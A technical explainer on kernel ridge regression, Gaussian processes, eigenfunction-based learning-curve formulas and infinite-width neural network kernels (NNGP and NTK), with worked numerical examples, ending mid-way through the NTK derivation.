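# Kernel Methods and Gaussian Processes Compared with Neural Networks: Accuracy, Scaling Limits and Inductive Bias

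## How kernel regression and Gaussian processes make predictions

Kernel methods are machine-learning algorithms that predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Gaussian processes (GPs) use the same kernels in a probability model, which adds an error bar to each prediction. Neural networks, which dominate most of machine learning today, differ in that training changes their internal representation of the input as well as the final prediction rule.

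Both approaches apply to supervised learning, the task of predicting a target y from an input x after seeing n example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The task is regression if the target is a number and classification if it is a label. Regression has simpler formulas, and people who use kernels often treat classification as regression by coding the labels as numbers such as +1 and −1.

### Features, kernels and inner products

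Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, f(x) = w·x, so it fits poorly when the true relationship is nonlinear. The usual fix is to apply a feature map φ, which turns the input into a longer vector, and then fit a linear function of that vector, f(x) = w·φ(x). For example, if x is a single number and φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²), a linear function of the features is a quadratic function of x.

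The inner product of two such feature vectors (multiply matching entries, then add) comes out as

φ(x)·φ(x′) = 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′² = (1 + xx′)².

The right-hand side can be evaluated without computing the features. This saves little computation in this example, but for a 100-by-100-pixel image the same degree-two map has about 50 million features, whereas (1 + x·x′)² takes 10,000 multiplications and one squaring.

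A kernel is any function that equals an inner product of features, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). A symmetric function is a kernel if and only if the double sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for every choice of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. Every kernel meets this condition because the sum is the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ). The converse is a theorem from 1950 that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) use throughout *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. A practitioner can therefore write down a sensible similarity score and check the condition without working out the features. The inputs need not be vectors. Kanagawa and colleagues list kernels for text strings, graphs and the binary "fingerprints" that chemists use to describe molecules.

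It remains to show that regression needs nothing beyond inner products. Suppose the method picks w to minimise

Σᵢ (w·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

the squared error on the training set plus a penalty, of strength λ > 0, on large weights. Split w into a part built from the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part changes no prediction on the training set, yet it makes w longer and the penalty bigger, so the best w has none of it. Hence w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ) for some numbers αᵢ, and the prediction is

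f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x).

This result is the representer theorem. It leaves n unknowns to solve for, even if the feature vector is infinitely long. *Regression*, a chapter of the 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams, gives the geometric reason, which is that n data points can span at most n dimensions of the feature space.

### Kernel ridge regression

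Let K be the kernel matrix, the n by n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and let y be the vector of training targets. Substituting the sum for w turns the objective into ‖Kα − y‖² + λαᵀKα. Setting its derivative to zero gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix, and so

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Here k(x, X) is the row of n kernel values, or similarities, between the new input and the training inputs. This is kernel ridge regression. Fitting means solving one linear system, and each prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. The objective is convex, so there are no bad local minima, and the answer does not depend on a random starting point. However, solving the system directly takes time proportional to n³.

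Reducing λ towards zero brings the fitted curve closer to the training targets, while increasing it flattens the curve towards zero. The penalised quantity, ‖w‖², also measures the function's complexity, since for the usual kernels wigglier functions need larger weights. The set of functions with finite ‖w‖ is the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

### The Gaussian process view

GP regression derives the same formula from probability. A GP is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel define the GP. The kernel gives the covariance between function values, so similar inputs have strongly correlated values. Most users set the mean to zero, which is reasonable because they can subtract the average from the data first (Lin, 2025, *Scalable Gaussian Processes*).

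Now assume that each training target is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Before anyone looks at the data, the targets y and the unknown value f(x) at a new input are jointly Gaussian. The textbook rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another then gives the posterior, the distribution of f(x) after seeing y. It is Gaussian too, with

mean m(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

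variance v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x).

The GP's posterior mean equals the kernel ridge regression prediction when both use the same kernel and λ = σ². Kanagawa and colleagues trace this identity to a 1970 paper by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba. (Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared error over the n examples instead of summing it as above, so their condition is λ = σ²/n.) Any difference between the two methods on a benchmark of point predictions therefore comes from how people choose the kernel and noise level. The GP also gives a variance for each prediction.

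That variance equals k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, minus an amount that depends on how similar x is to the training inputs. The targets y do not appear in it, so a GP's error bars reflect where the training inputs lie, and even a very poor fit does not widen them unless someone re-tunes the kernel or the noise level in response. If the kernel is wrong for the problem, the error bars are wrong too. Kanagawa and colleagues also derive an interpretation without probability, in which the square root of v(x) + σ² is the worst error that kernel ridge regression can make at a new input x, over all noisy functions whose complexity stays below a fixed bound.

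### The standard kernels and the smoothness they assume

Three kernels, or families of kernels, cover most practice. All of them depend only on the distance r between the two inputs and on a length scale ℓ, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The Laplace kernel is exp(−r/ℓ). The Matérn family, named after the Swedish statistician Bertil Matérn, has an extra smoothness parameter ν > 0 and the general form

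k(r) = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν) r/ℓ)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) r/ℓ),

where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν (no relation to the kernel matrix) is a modified Bessel function. Few people ever evaluate that expression, since it collapses to something simple at the values of ν in common use.

| Kernel | Formula | Functions drawn from the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (Matérn, ν = 1/2) | exp(−r/ℓ) | continuous, but without a continuous derivative |
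| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3r/ℓ) exp(−√3r/ℓ) | one continuous derivative |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | (1 + √5r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5r/ℓ) | two continuous derivatives |
| Gaussian (the limit ν → ∞) | exp(−r²/2ℓ²) | derivatives of every order |

The derivative counts in the Matérn rows are exact. Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues (2023) proved in *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel* that with ν = n + 1/2 the sampled functions have exactly n continuous derivatives.

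The Gaussian kernel is the popular default, but it makes the strongest smoothness assumption in the table. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, report the statistician Michael Stein's view that such extreme smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and that the Matérn family is a better choice. Da Costa and colleagues recommend sample functions as rough as the problem permits, to avoid the overconfident error bars that come from assuming too much smoothness. Rasmussen and Williams think that with a finite, noisy training set it is probably very hard to distinguish a Matérn parameter of ν = 7/2 from any higher value, including the Gaussian limit.

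### A worked example with two training points

Take two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, and noise variance 0.1. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, and each input has kernel value 1 with itself. Adding the noise variance to the diagonal gives

K + 0.1I = [1.1, 0.607; 0.607, 1.1],

with determinant 1.21 − 0.368 = 0.842. Inverting this matrix and multiplying by y = (0, 1) gives the weights α = (−0.720, 1.306).

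At x = 0.5 the new input is equally far from both training inputs, with kernel value exp(−1/8) = 0.882 to each. The prediction is 0.882 × (−0.720 + 1.306) = 0.52. The variance is 1 − 0.913 = 0.087, which makes the error bar, at one standard deviation, 0.30. (A new noisy measurement at 0.5 would scatter more widely, with variance 0.087 + 0.1.)

At x = 5 the kernel values are exp(−12.5) = 0.000004 and exp(−8) = 0.0003. Both are practically zero, so the prediction is 0.0004 and the standard deviation is 1.00, almost exactly the prior mean of 0 and prior standard deviation of 1. A person might extend the line through the two points and guess 5, and a linear model would do roughly the same. A GP with this kernel instead returns to its prior mean and full prior uncertainty a few length scales from the data. The large standard deviation is a useful warning that there are no data nearby, but the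 predicted mean is worthless as an extrapolation.

The fitted curve also misses its training points, with values of 0.07 at x = 0 and 0.87 at x = 1. This happens because, with an assumed noise variance of 0.1, some of the gap between the two targets could be measurement error, so the penalty pulls the fitted values closer together.

### Choosing the settings by marginal likelihood

The example took ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1 as given. In practice somebody has to choose them, and the GP view supplies a criterion, the marginal likelihood: the probability density that the GP assigns to the training targets, averaged over all the functions it might have produced. For a zero-mean GP its logarithm is

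log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is higher when the settings fit the observed targets well. The second is higher for simpler priors. A flexible prior spreads its probability over many possible sets of targets, so its covariance matrix has a large determinant, which lowers the second term. The third term is a constant. For the two-point example, with the noise variance held at 0.1, the terms are as follows.

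| Length scale ℓ | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Total with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.10 | −2.39 |
| 1 | −0.65 | +0.09 | −2.41 |
| 3 | −1.75 | +0.58 | −3.01 |

A length scale of 3 makes the functions nearly flat. The complexity term favours this, but flat functions make targets as different as 0 and 1 improbable, so the total drops. The other two rows have almost the same total, although their predictions differ greatly. At x = 0.5, a length scale of 0.1 gives 0.00 ± 1.00, while a length scale of 1 gives 0.52 ± 0.30. Two data points are too few to choose between them. With more data, the criterion usually separates the options clearly, and users maximise it by gradient ascent. Lin describes this as the gold standard for choosing GP settings, but notes that the ideal balance between fit and complexity is guaranteed only "in theory". Users of kernel ridge regression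 more often hold back part of the data and keep the settings that predict that part best.

### Inductive bias, and fixed against learned features

Infinitely many functions pass close to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). A learner's inductive bias is the set of preferences that determines which of them it selects. Without an inductive bias, no method could predict the output at a new input, because the training data alone are compatible with every value there.

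The inductive bias of a kernel method is explicit, because the kernel and the noise level determine it completely. In the example, replacing the Gaussian kernel with the Laplace kernel, while keeping the same data, ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, changes the prediction at x = 0.5 from 0.52 ± 0.30 to 0.41 ± 0.71. The Laplace kernel allows much rougher functions, so the two neighbouring data points provide less information about the point between them, and the prediction moves closer to zero.

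A fixed kernel is one whose form does not depend on the training targets, apart from a few tuned settings such as ℓ. Its feature map φ is set before training starts, and the data determine only the weights on those features. A neural network can also take the form f(x) = w·φ(x), where the last layer supplies w and the earlier layers supply φ, but training adjusts φ as well as w. This feature learning changes the representation, and with it which inputs count as similar, to suit the task. The objective is then no longer convex, and there is no closed-form solution. *Regression* mentions such adaptive features only in a footnote, as a seemingly useful extension that is "much harder to treat" except when the network is infinitely wide.

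Lin notes that GP users commonly give each input its own length scale, and tuning these by marginal likelihood can switch off irrelevant inputs, which is a modest kind of feature learning. But this tuning only rescales the existing inputs. A network's layers can combine thousands of pixels into a detector for an edge or an eye, which no choice of length scales in a Gaussian kernel can do.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

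The method now called GP prediction is older than machine learning. Geostatisticians called it kriging and used it to estimate ore deposits from scattered samples. Kernel classifiers date from 1964. Kernels became a mainstream tool in the 1990s through the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin in feature space. It rivalled the neural networks of the day on tasks such as handwriting recognition, and it had a convex training problem and a well-developed theory. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled random weights becomes a GP as the layer grows infinitely wide. This led some researchers to question whether neural networks were worth the trouble.

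In 2012 a deep convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet photograph-labelling competition by a wide margin over systems that fed hand-designed features to conventional classifiers. Within a few years, neural networks had similar success in speech recognition and translation. Kernel methods were no longer the default for large problems, but some practitioners still use them where data are scarce or error bars matter.

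## What a fixed kernel learns first, and how much data it needs

Theorists split a kernel into eigenfunctions because it is hard to tell from a formula such as exp(−r²/2ℓ²) which targets a kernel method will fit well. Eigenfunctions are basic functions that the method learns more or less separately. Each has an eigenvalue, which largely determines how many examples the method needs to learn it.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

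Suppose the inputs come from a probability distribution p. A function φ is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging it against the kernel gives back the same function, multiplied by a number λ:

average over x′ of k(x, x′)φ(x′) = λφ(x).

The number λ is the eigenvalue, and it is never negative. One can choose the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … so that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. The kernel is then

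k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′),

which is an inner product of the features √λᵢ·φᵢ(x).

The target can be written as f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ. To reproduce vᵢφᵢ, the regression has to put a weight of vᵢ/√λᵢ on the i-th feature, which adds vᵢ²/λᵢ to the penalty ‖w‖². If one eigenvalue is 1,000 times smaller than another, the same amount of its eigenfunction adds 1,000 times as much to the penalty. The method therefore fits the training targets with large-eigenvalue functions as far as it can. This preference, known as spectral bias, favours smooth functions when the kernel is one of the usual ones. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, for example, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall as the frequency rises.

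The eigenfunctions depend on p as well as on k, so the same kernel can have quite different preferences on two datasets.

### The learning-curve formulas

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure success by a quantity they call learnability. It is the average over p of the product of the target, scaled to have mean square 1, and the function that kernel ridge regression fits to it. For an eigenfunction, learnability lies between 0 (the fit contains none of it) and 1 (all of it). They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples, when there is no ridge penalty, and to less when there is one. The kernel affects only how the total of n is divided among the functions, so no kernel does well on every target. Raising one eigenvalue can only lower the learnability of the other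 eigenfunctions.

Let δ be the ridge, the penalty strength that appeared as λ in the regression formulas earlier. The distribution of learnability depends on a single number κ > 0, the solution of

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The learnability of the i-th eigenfunction is then

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and where the target contains vᵢφᵢ, the fitted function contains Lᵢvᵢφᵢ on average. If the labels carry noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a new noisy label is

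test error = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²].

So κ works as a soft threshold. The method learns eigenfunctions with λᵢ far above κ almost completely and misses those far below it. As n grows, κ falls and the method can learn more of the eigenfunctions.

When the learnabilities sum to much less than n, the equation for κ reduces to κ ≈ δ/n. Then Lᵢ = nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + δ), which is the usual shrinkage in ridge regression when the features do not interfere with each other. In general they do interfere. Each eigenfunction with λᵢ far below κ adds about λᵢ/κ to the sum of learnabilities, so together these eigenfunctions act as an extra ridge, equal to the sum of their eigenvalues, on top of δ. This is one reason kernel regression with δ = 0 can predict reasonably well even though it fits noisy training points exactly.

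The factor n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) measures how much the fit amplifies noise. It becomes very large when about n eigenfunctions have learnability close to 1 and the rest have almost none, which happens if the eigenvalues drop sharply near the n-th. Simon and colleagues attribute double descent to this amplification. In double descent, test error rises to a peak as n approaches the number of usable features, then falls.

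### How far to trust the formulas

The rule that learnabilities sum to n is exact. The other formulas are approximations, because their derivation replaces the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian random variables of the same variance. They become exact only in a limit where n grows in proportion to the number of eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) relies on the formulas but states that these conditions "emphatically do not apply to any realistic instance of KRR" (kernel ridge regression).

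The formulas have done much better in experiments than that suggests. Simon and colleagues tested them on a circle, a sphere and a hypercube, and on two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They used a kernel computed from the architecture of an infinitely wide network, and trained real networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The predicted learnability and test error agreed well with the results for both. They did not test convolutional kernels on large datasets, partly because of the computation required, but they cite earlier work by Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt, in which similar equations closely matched kernel regression on CIFAR-100.

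Mathematicians had proved formulas of this kind for inputs spread evenly in all directions, and *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) extended the proof to polynomial kernels on Gaussian data whose variance differs between directions.

### Inputs spread evenly on a sphere

The formulas have drastic consequences when the inputs have many dimensions and their distribution is the same in every direction. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the distance or the inner product between two inputs. Rotating the whole dataset changes neither the kernel values nor p, so the kernel treats all directions alike. Its eigenfunctions are polynomials, and all those of the same degree share one eigenvalue.

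There are 100 independent functions of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3, or roughly dᵐ/m! of degree m. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, the average of k(x, x), so each function of degree m has an eigenvalue of order d⁻ᵐ at most. To learn any one function of degree m, the method needs enough data to learn all the functions of that degree.

Suppose the kernel divides its total equally among degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there is no ridge. Solving for κ gives the learnability of a single function of each degree.

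| Training examples | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

At 10,000 examples, about 6,900 of the 10,000 units of learnability go to functions of degree 3, but there are so many of them that each gets only 0.04 units. If the target is a cubic function, the test error is 1.17 times the target's variance, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The regression fits the training data with simpler functions that happen to match the cubic at those points but are wrong elsewhere. Simon and colleagues show that for a target with a small enough eigenvalue, test error starts rising with the first example.

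Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the general result for data on a high-dimensional sphere. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin at both ends, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. The learning curve is a staircase. Test error stays flat while n grows by a factor of order d, then drops as the next degree comes within reach. (At d = 100 the first steps are shorter than this, since the count of functions rises 50-fold from degree 1 to degree 2 and 34-fold from degree 2 to degree 3.)

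This is the curse of dimensionality for kernels, and it can affect simple targets. The product x₁x₂x₃ involves only three of the 100 inputs, yet the kernel gives it the same small eigenvalue as every other cubic. Some networks provably need much less data for such targets because they can learn which inputs matter, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

Parity is the extreme case. Each input is a string of d values, each either +1 or −1, and the target is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of +1s is even or odd. For odd d, Simon and colleagues use the sum rule to show that any rotation-invariant kernel has test error of at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². Reducing the error to a quarter of the target's variance therefore takes at least 2^(d−2) examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

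### Why concentrated data need fewer examples

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If images were spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, learning quadratic functions would take about 4.7 million examples and cubic functions about 4.8 billion. But neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values, so a few directions, such as overall brightness, account for most of the variance.

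Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, analyzed the effect of such concentration on Gaussian data. They assumed that the variance along the j-th direction, σⱼ, is proportional to j^(−α) and that the total variance is 1. For an inner-product kernel, the eigenvalue of a polynomial is then roughly a product of variances, one for each variable multiplied together in the polynomial. A quadratic function of the j-th direction therefore has an eigenvalue proportional to σⱼ², which falls from σ₁² for the first direction to σ_d² for the last.

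With d = 100 and α = 0.5, the largest variance is 0.054 and the smallest is 0.0054, compared with 0.01 each if all directions were equal. One over the squared variance gives a rough guide to the number of examples needed, about 350 for the first direction and 35,000 for the last, against 10,000 for evenly spread data. In general, for α below 1, a polynomial of degree m in the leading directions takes about d^(m(1−α)) examples instead of dᵐ. This number depends on the effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest, which here is about 19 instead of 100.

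The benefit depends on the target. Wortsman and Loureiro ran kernel regression in 100 dimensions on a sum of polynomials of degrees 1 to 3 in a single direction. When this was the first direction and α was 0.9, the error approached zero over a range of n where it stayed on a plateau for evenly spread data. When it was the last direction, the error stayed on the same plateau for every α they tried.

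Rizzi and colleagues turn this into a precise condition on how quickly the target's coefficients decay from the leading directions to the trailing ones. If they decay more slowly than a certain rate, learning the degree-m part of the target still takes on the order of dᵐ examples, as it would if the data were not concentrated. The coefficients of a target that depends on one randomly oriented direction decay more slowly than that for every α below 1. This last result assumes a conjecture about the eigenfunctions, for which they give numerical evidence. Concentrated inputs therefore help avoid the curse of dimensionality only if the labels depend mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

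### Predicting learning curves on real images

Karkada and colleagues tested in October 2025 whether actual images and labels are like this. They started with an ansatz, an assumed form for the eigenfunctions, and then checked it against data. Let z₁, z₂, … be the coordinates of an image along the principal directions of the dataset, each rescaled to variance 1, and let γ₁, γ₂, … be the original variances. The ansatz is that the eigenfunctions of any rotation-invariant kernel are approximately Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and (z₁² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of a polynomial of degree m is a coefficient cₘ multiplied by the corresponding variance for each factor, so z₁z₂ has eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂.

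The kernel enters only through the coefficients cₘ. For the Gaussian kernel, cₘ is proportional to ℓ^(−2m), where ℓ is the length scale. Doubling ℓ divides the eigenvalues of linear functions by 4 and those of cubics by 64, relative to that of the constant function, so a wider kernel weights low degrees more heavily.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds for Gaussian data in two limits, one where the Gaussian kernel is very wide and one where the coefficients of an inner-product kernel fall very fast. On real data they used it as follows:

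1. Measure the covariance matrix of the inputs and compute the eigenvalues from it.
2. Estimate the coefficients vᵢ of the target from labelled examples.
3. Put both into the learning-curve formulas.

No step requires building or diagonalising a kernel matrix. The second step needs care because Hermite polynomials are not orthogonal on data that are not exactly Gaussian. Making 30,000 polynomials orthogonal on a sample of 80,000 images addressed this problem.

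The datasets were CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-32 (ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). The targets included artificial polynomials and real distinctions, such as telling vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. The predicted test error follows the measured curves closely in the main plots, though the paper gives no overall figure for the discrepancy. The paper also predicts how many examples it takes to bring the error on various polynomials of ImageNet-32 down to 0.5. These numbers were about right, which is harder to achieve than getting the trend right. Predictions that instead modelled the images as equally spread in all directions were clearly wrong.

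They measured how concentrated the variance of images is by computing an effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², where γᵢ is the variance in direction i. It equals d if all d directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have 3,072 values each, but their effective dimension was about 9.

The ansatz fails in three situations. The first is when the kernel is too narrow, which gives high-degree polynomials eigenvalues that are far too large. The second is when the effective dimension is low. This affects the Laplace kernel and the kernels of infinitely wide networks with rectified linear units, but not the Gaussian kernel, because it is smooth. An effective dimension of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. The third is when the data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on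 a table of mushroom characteristics, where the predictions had roughly the right trend but the wrong numbers.

In the main tests with the Laplace kernel and the network kernel, Karkada and colleagues first evened out the variances somewhat and scaled every image to the same length. Both steps bring the data closer to the conditions the ansatz requires, and without the scaling, the Laplace predictions on real labels were poor. The method also needs about as many labelled examples as the largest training set whose error it predicts, so it is better suited to explaining kernel learning curves than to forecasting them before collecting data.

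### Power-law spectra and scaling exponents

On natural data, kernel eigenvalues often fall as a power of their rank, λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−γ) for some γ > 0 (unrelated to the variances γᵢ above). When they do, there are no large groups of equal eigenvalues, so test error falls smoothly, roughly as a power of n, instead of in a staircase.

The exponent follows from the learning-curve formulas. With no ridge and no noise, n units of learnability are enough for roughly the first n eigenfunctions, so κ falls to about the size of the n-th eigenvalue. If the target has weights of similar size on all the features, then vᵢ² ∝ λᵢ. The error comes mainly from the eigenfunctions beyond the n-th, so it scales as the sum of i^(−1−γ) over i > n, which is proportional to n^(−γ). With γ = 0.5, halving the error takes four times the data.

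Noise slows learning. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) analyses a model with fixed Gaussian features, where gradient descent adjusts only their weights and every step includes random noise. It finds that test error falls as n^(−γ/(1+γ)) if training stops at the best moment. For γ = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times the data. The exponent cannot exceed 1, however steep the spectrum is.

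Their simulations, with γ = 0.5 and 1,000 features, broadly agreed with this, but the curves were not pure power laws. Using N features instead of infinitely many introduces a correction proportional to N^(−γ). Here N^(−γ) is about 0.03, and the correction is too large to ignore. Fitting a straight line to a log-log plot from a small experiment may therefore give the wrong exponent.

The power law in a kernel's eigenvalues can come directly from the inputs. Wortsman and Loureiro showed that if the input variances fall as j^(−α) with α > 1, the eigenvalues of a kernel such as (x·x′)³ fall with the same exponent α, up to logarithmic factors. Rizzi and colleagues found that in this regime, without a ridge, label noise adds an error that stays constant as n grows. With a fixed ridge, this error shrinks as about n^(−1+1/α), but the kernel learns the target more slowly. On a real image dataset,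 the learning-curve exponent depends on the labels as well as the spectrum, and has to be measured.

### The same order during training

Spectral bias also determines what a kernel method learns first. If gradient descent fits the weights, the error along the i-th eigenfunction shrinks roughly as exp(−nλᵢt) after training time t. Kramp and colleagues found that interaction between eigenfunctions slows this down but doesn't change the order, so the method learns functions with large eigenvalues earlier and more accurately. Noise builds up over time, so stopping early helps. In their model, the best stopping time depends on the noise level and γ, but not on n.

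Stopping early has much the same effect as using a larger ridge, with n/δ corresponding to training time. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues observed that early in training, a neural network's test error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set. Simon and colleagues explained this using the link between early stopping and the ridge. In the kernel formulas, κ is close to δ/n at this stage, so it depends only on the training time. Later κ reaches the lowest value that n examples allow, and after that only more data can reduce it. Kernel regression on MNIST gave curves of the same shape as a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections) on CIFAR-10.

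Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary three-layer networks, whose internal features changed during training, on one Hermite polynomial at a time, using both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m. Each polynomial's kernel eigenvalue λ predicted its training time well, but the time grew only as λ^(−1/2). When they rescaled the networks so that the weights barely moved, the time grew as 1/λ, as it does for a kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller thus took about 10 times as long to learn in the ordinary networks and 100 times as long in the rescaled ones.

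## Kernels derived from infinitely wide neural networks

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels depend only on the distance between two inputs, so they ignore other structure, such as which pixels are neighbours. A neural network's architecture can encode such structure. Researchers convert an architecture into a kernel by letting the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, so that averages over random weights become exact formulas. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel describes a network with random, untrained weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how gradient descent changes a network's predictions.

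### A random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = √(2/m) · Σⱼ bⱼ relu(aⱼ·x),

where relu(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Unit j has a vector of input weights aⱼ and a single output weight bⱼ. All the weights start as independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1.

For a given input, f(x) is a sum of m independent random terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as m grows. The multidimensional version of the theorem applies to the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so these are jointly Gaussian, and the random network is a GP. The mean is zero because the bⱼ average to zero. In the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), products of different units also average to zero, which leaves

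K(x, x′) = 2 · average over a of relu(a·x) relu(a·x′).

This is the NNGP kernel for one hidden layer. The covariance is the same at any width, but the distribution of the network's outputs becomes Gaussian only in the limit of infinite width.

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended Radford Neal's 1994 result from a single hidden layer to deep networks. Putting the kernel K into the GP formulas for the posterior mean and variance gives the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, with error bars, without training a network. The posterior mean can also be obtained without Bayesian inference, by freezing the random hidden layers and fitting only the output weights.

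### The arc-cosine recursion

The numbers a·x and a·x′ are jointly Gaussian, with variances ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² and covariance x·x′. The average therefore depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle ψ between them. For ReLU it has a closed form, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009 as the arc-cosine kernel:

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ · (sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ)/π.

The factor of 2 in the network's scaling compensates for ReLU setting half of its inputs to zero, so K(x, x) = ‖x‖².

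In a deeper network, the units of a very wide layer are themselves independent draws from a GP, so the central limit theorem applies again to the next layer. Start with K₀(x, x′) = x·x′. Given the kernel after l − 1 hidden layers, work out the angle from

cos ψ = Kₗ₋₁(x, x′)/√(Kₗ₋₁(x, x)·Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′))

and apply the arc-cosine formula with that angle to get Kₗ. The lengths don't change.

For two unit vectors at 60 degrees, ψ = π/3 and K₀ = 0.5. One hidden layer gives

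K₁ = (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/π = 0.609.

This corresponds to an angle of 52.5 degrees, so the layer has made the two inputs look more alike. Further layers continue the process.

| Hidden layers | Inputs at 60° | Inputs at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

After ten layers the kernel hardly distinguishes the two pairs. Lee and colleagues point out that every pair of inputs approaches perfect correlation as a ReLU network gets deeper, until the differences are too small for the computer to represent. Depth therefore needs tuning, like a length scale, and so do the variances of the weights and bias terms, which the formulas above leave out.

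### From gradient descent to the tangent kernel

The NNGP kernel involves no training of the hidden layers. To include it, let w be the list of all the weights in a network, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to each weight. Suppose gradient descent minimises the squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² in very small steps. The weights then change at the rate

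dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt, or

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced and named the NTK, written Θ. Θ(x, x′) is a kernel because it is an inner product of feature vectors, which are the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to its parameters. If the network's prediction on a training example xᵢ is too low, gradient descent on that example raises the prediction at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ).

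So far this is exact for a network of any size, but it is not yet very useful. The gradients depend on the current weights, so Θ is random at the start and changes as training proceeds. Both problems disappear in the infinite-width limit. For the network with one hidden layer,

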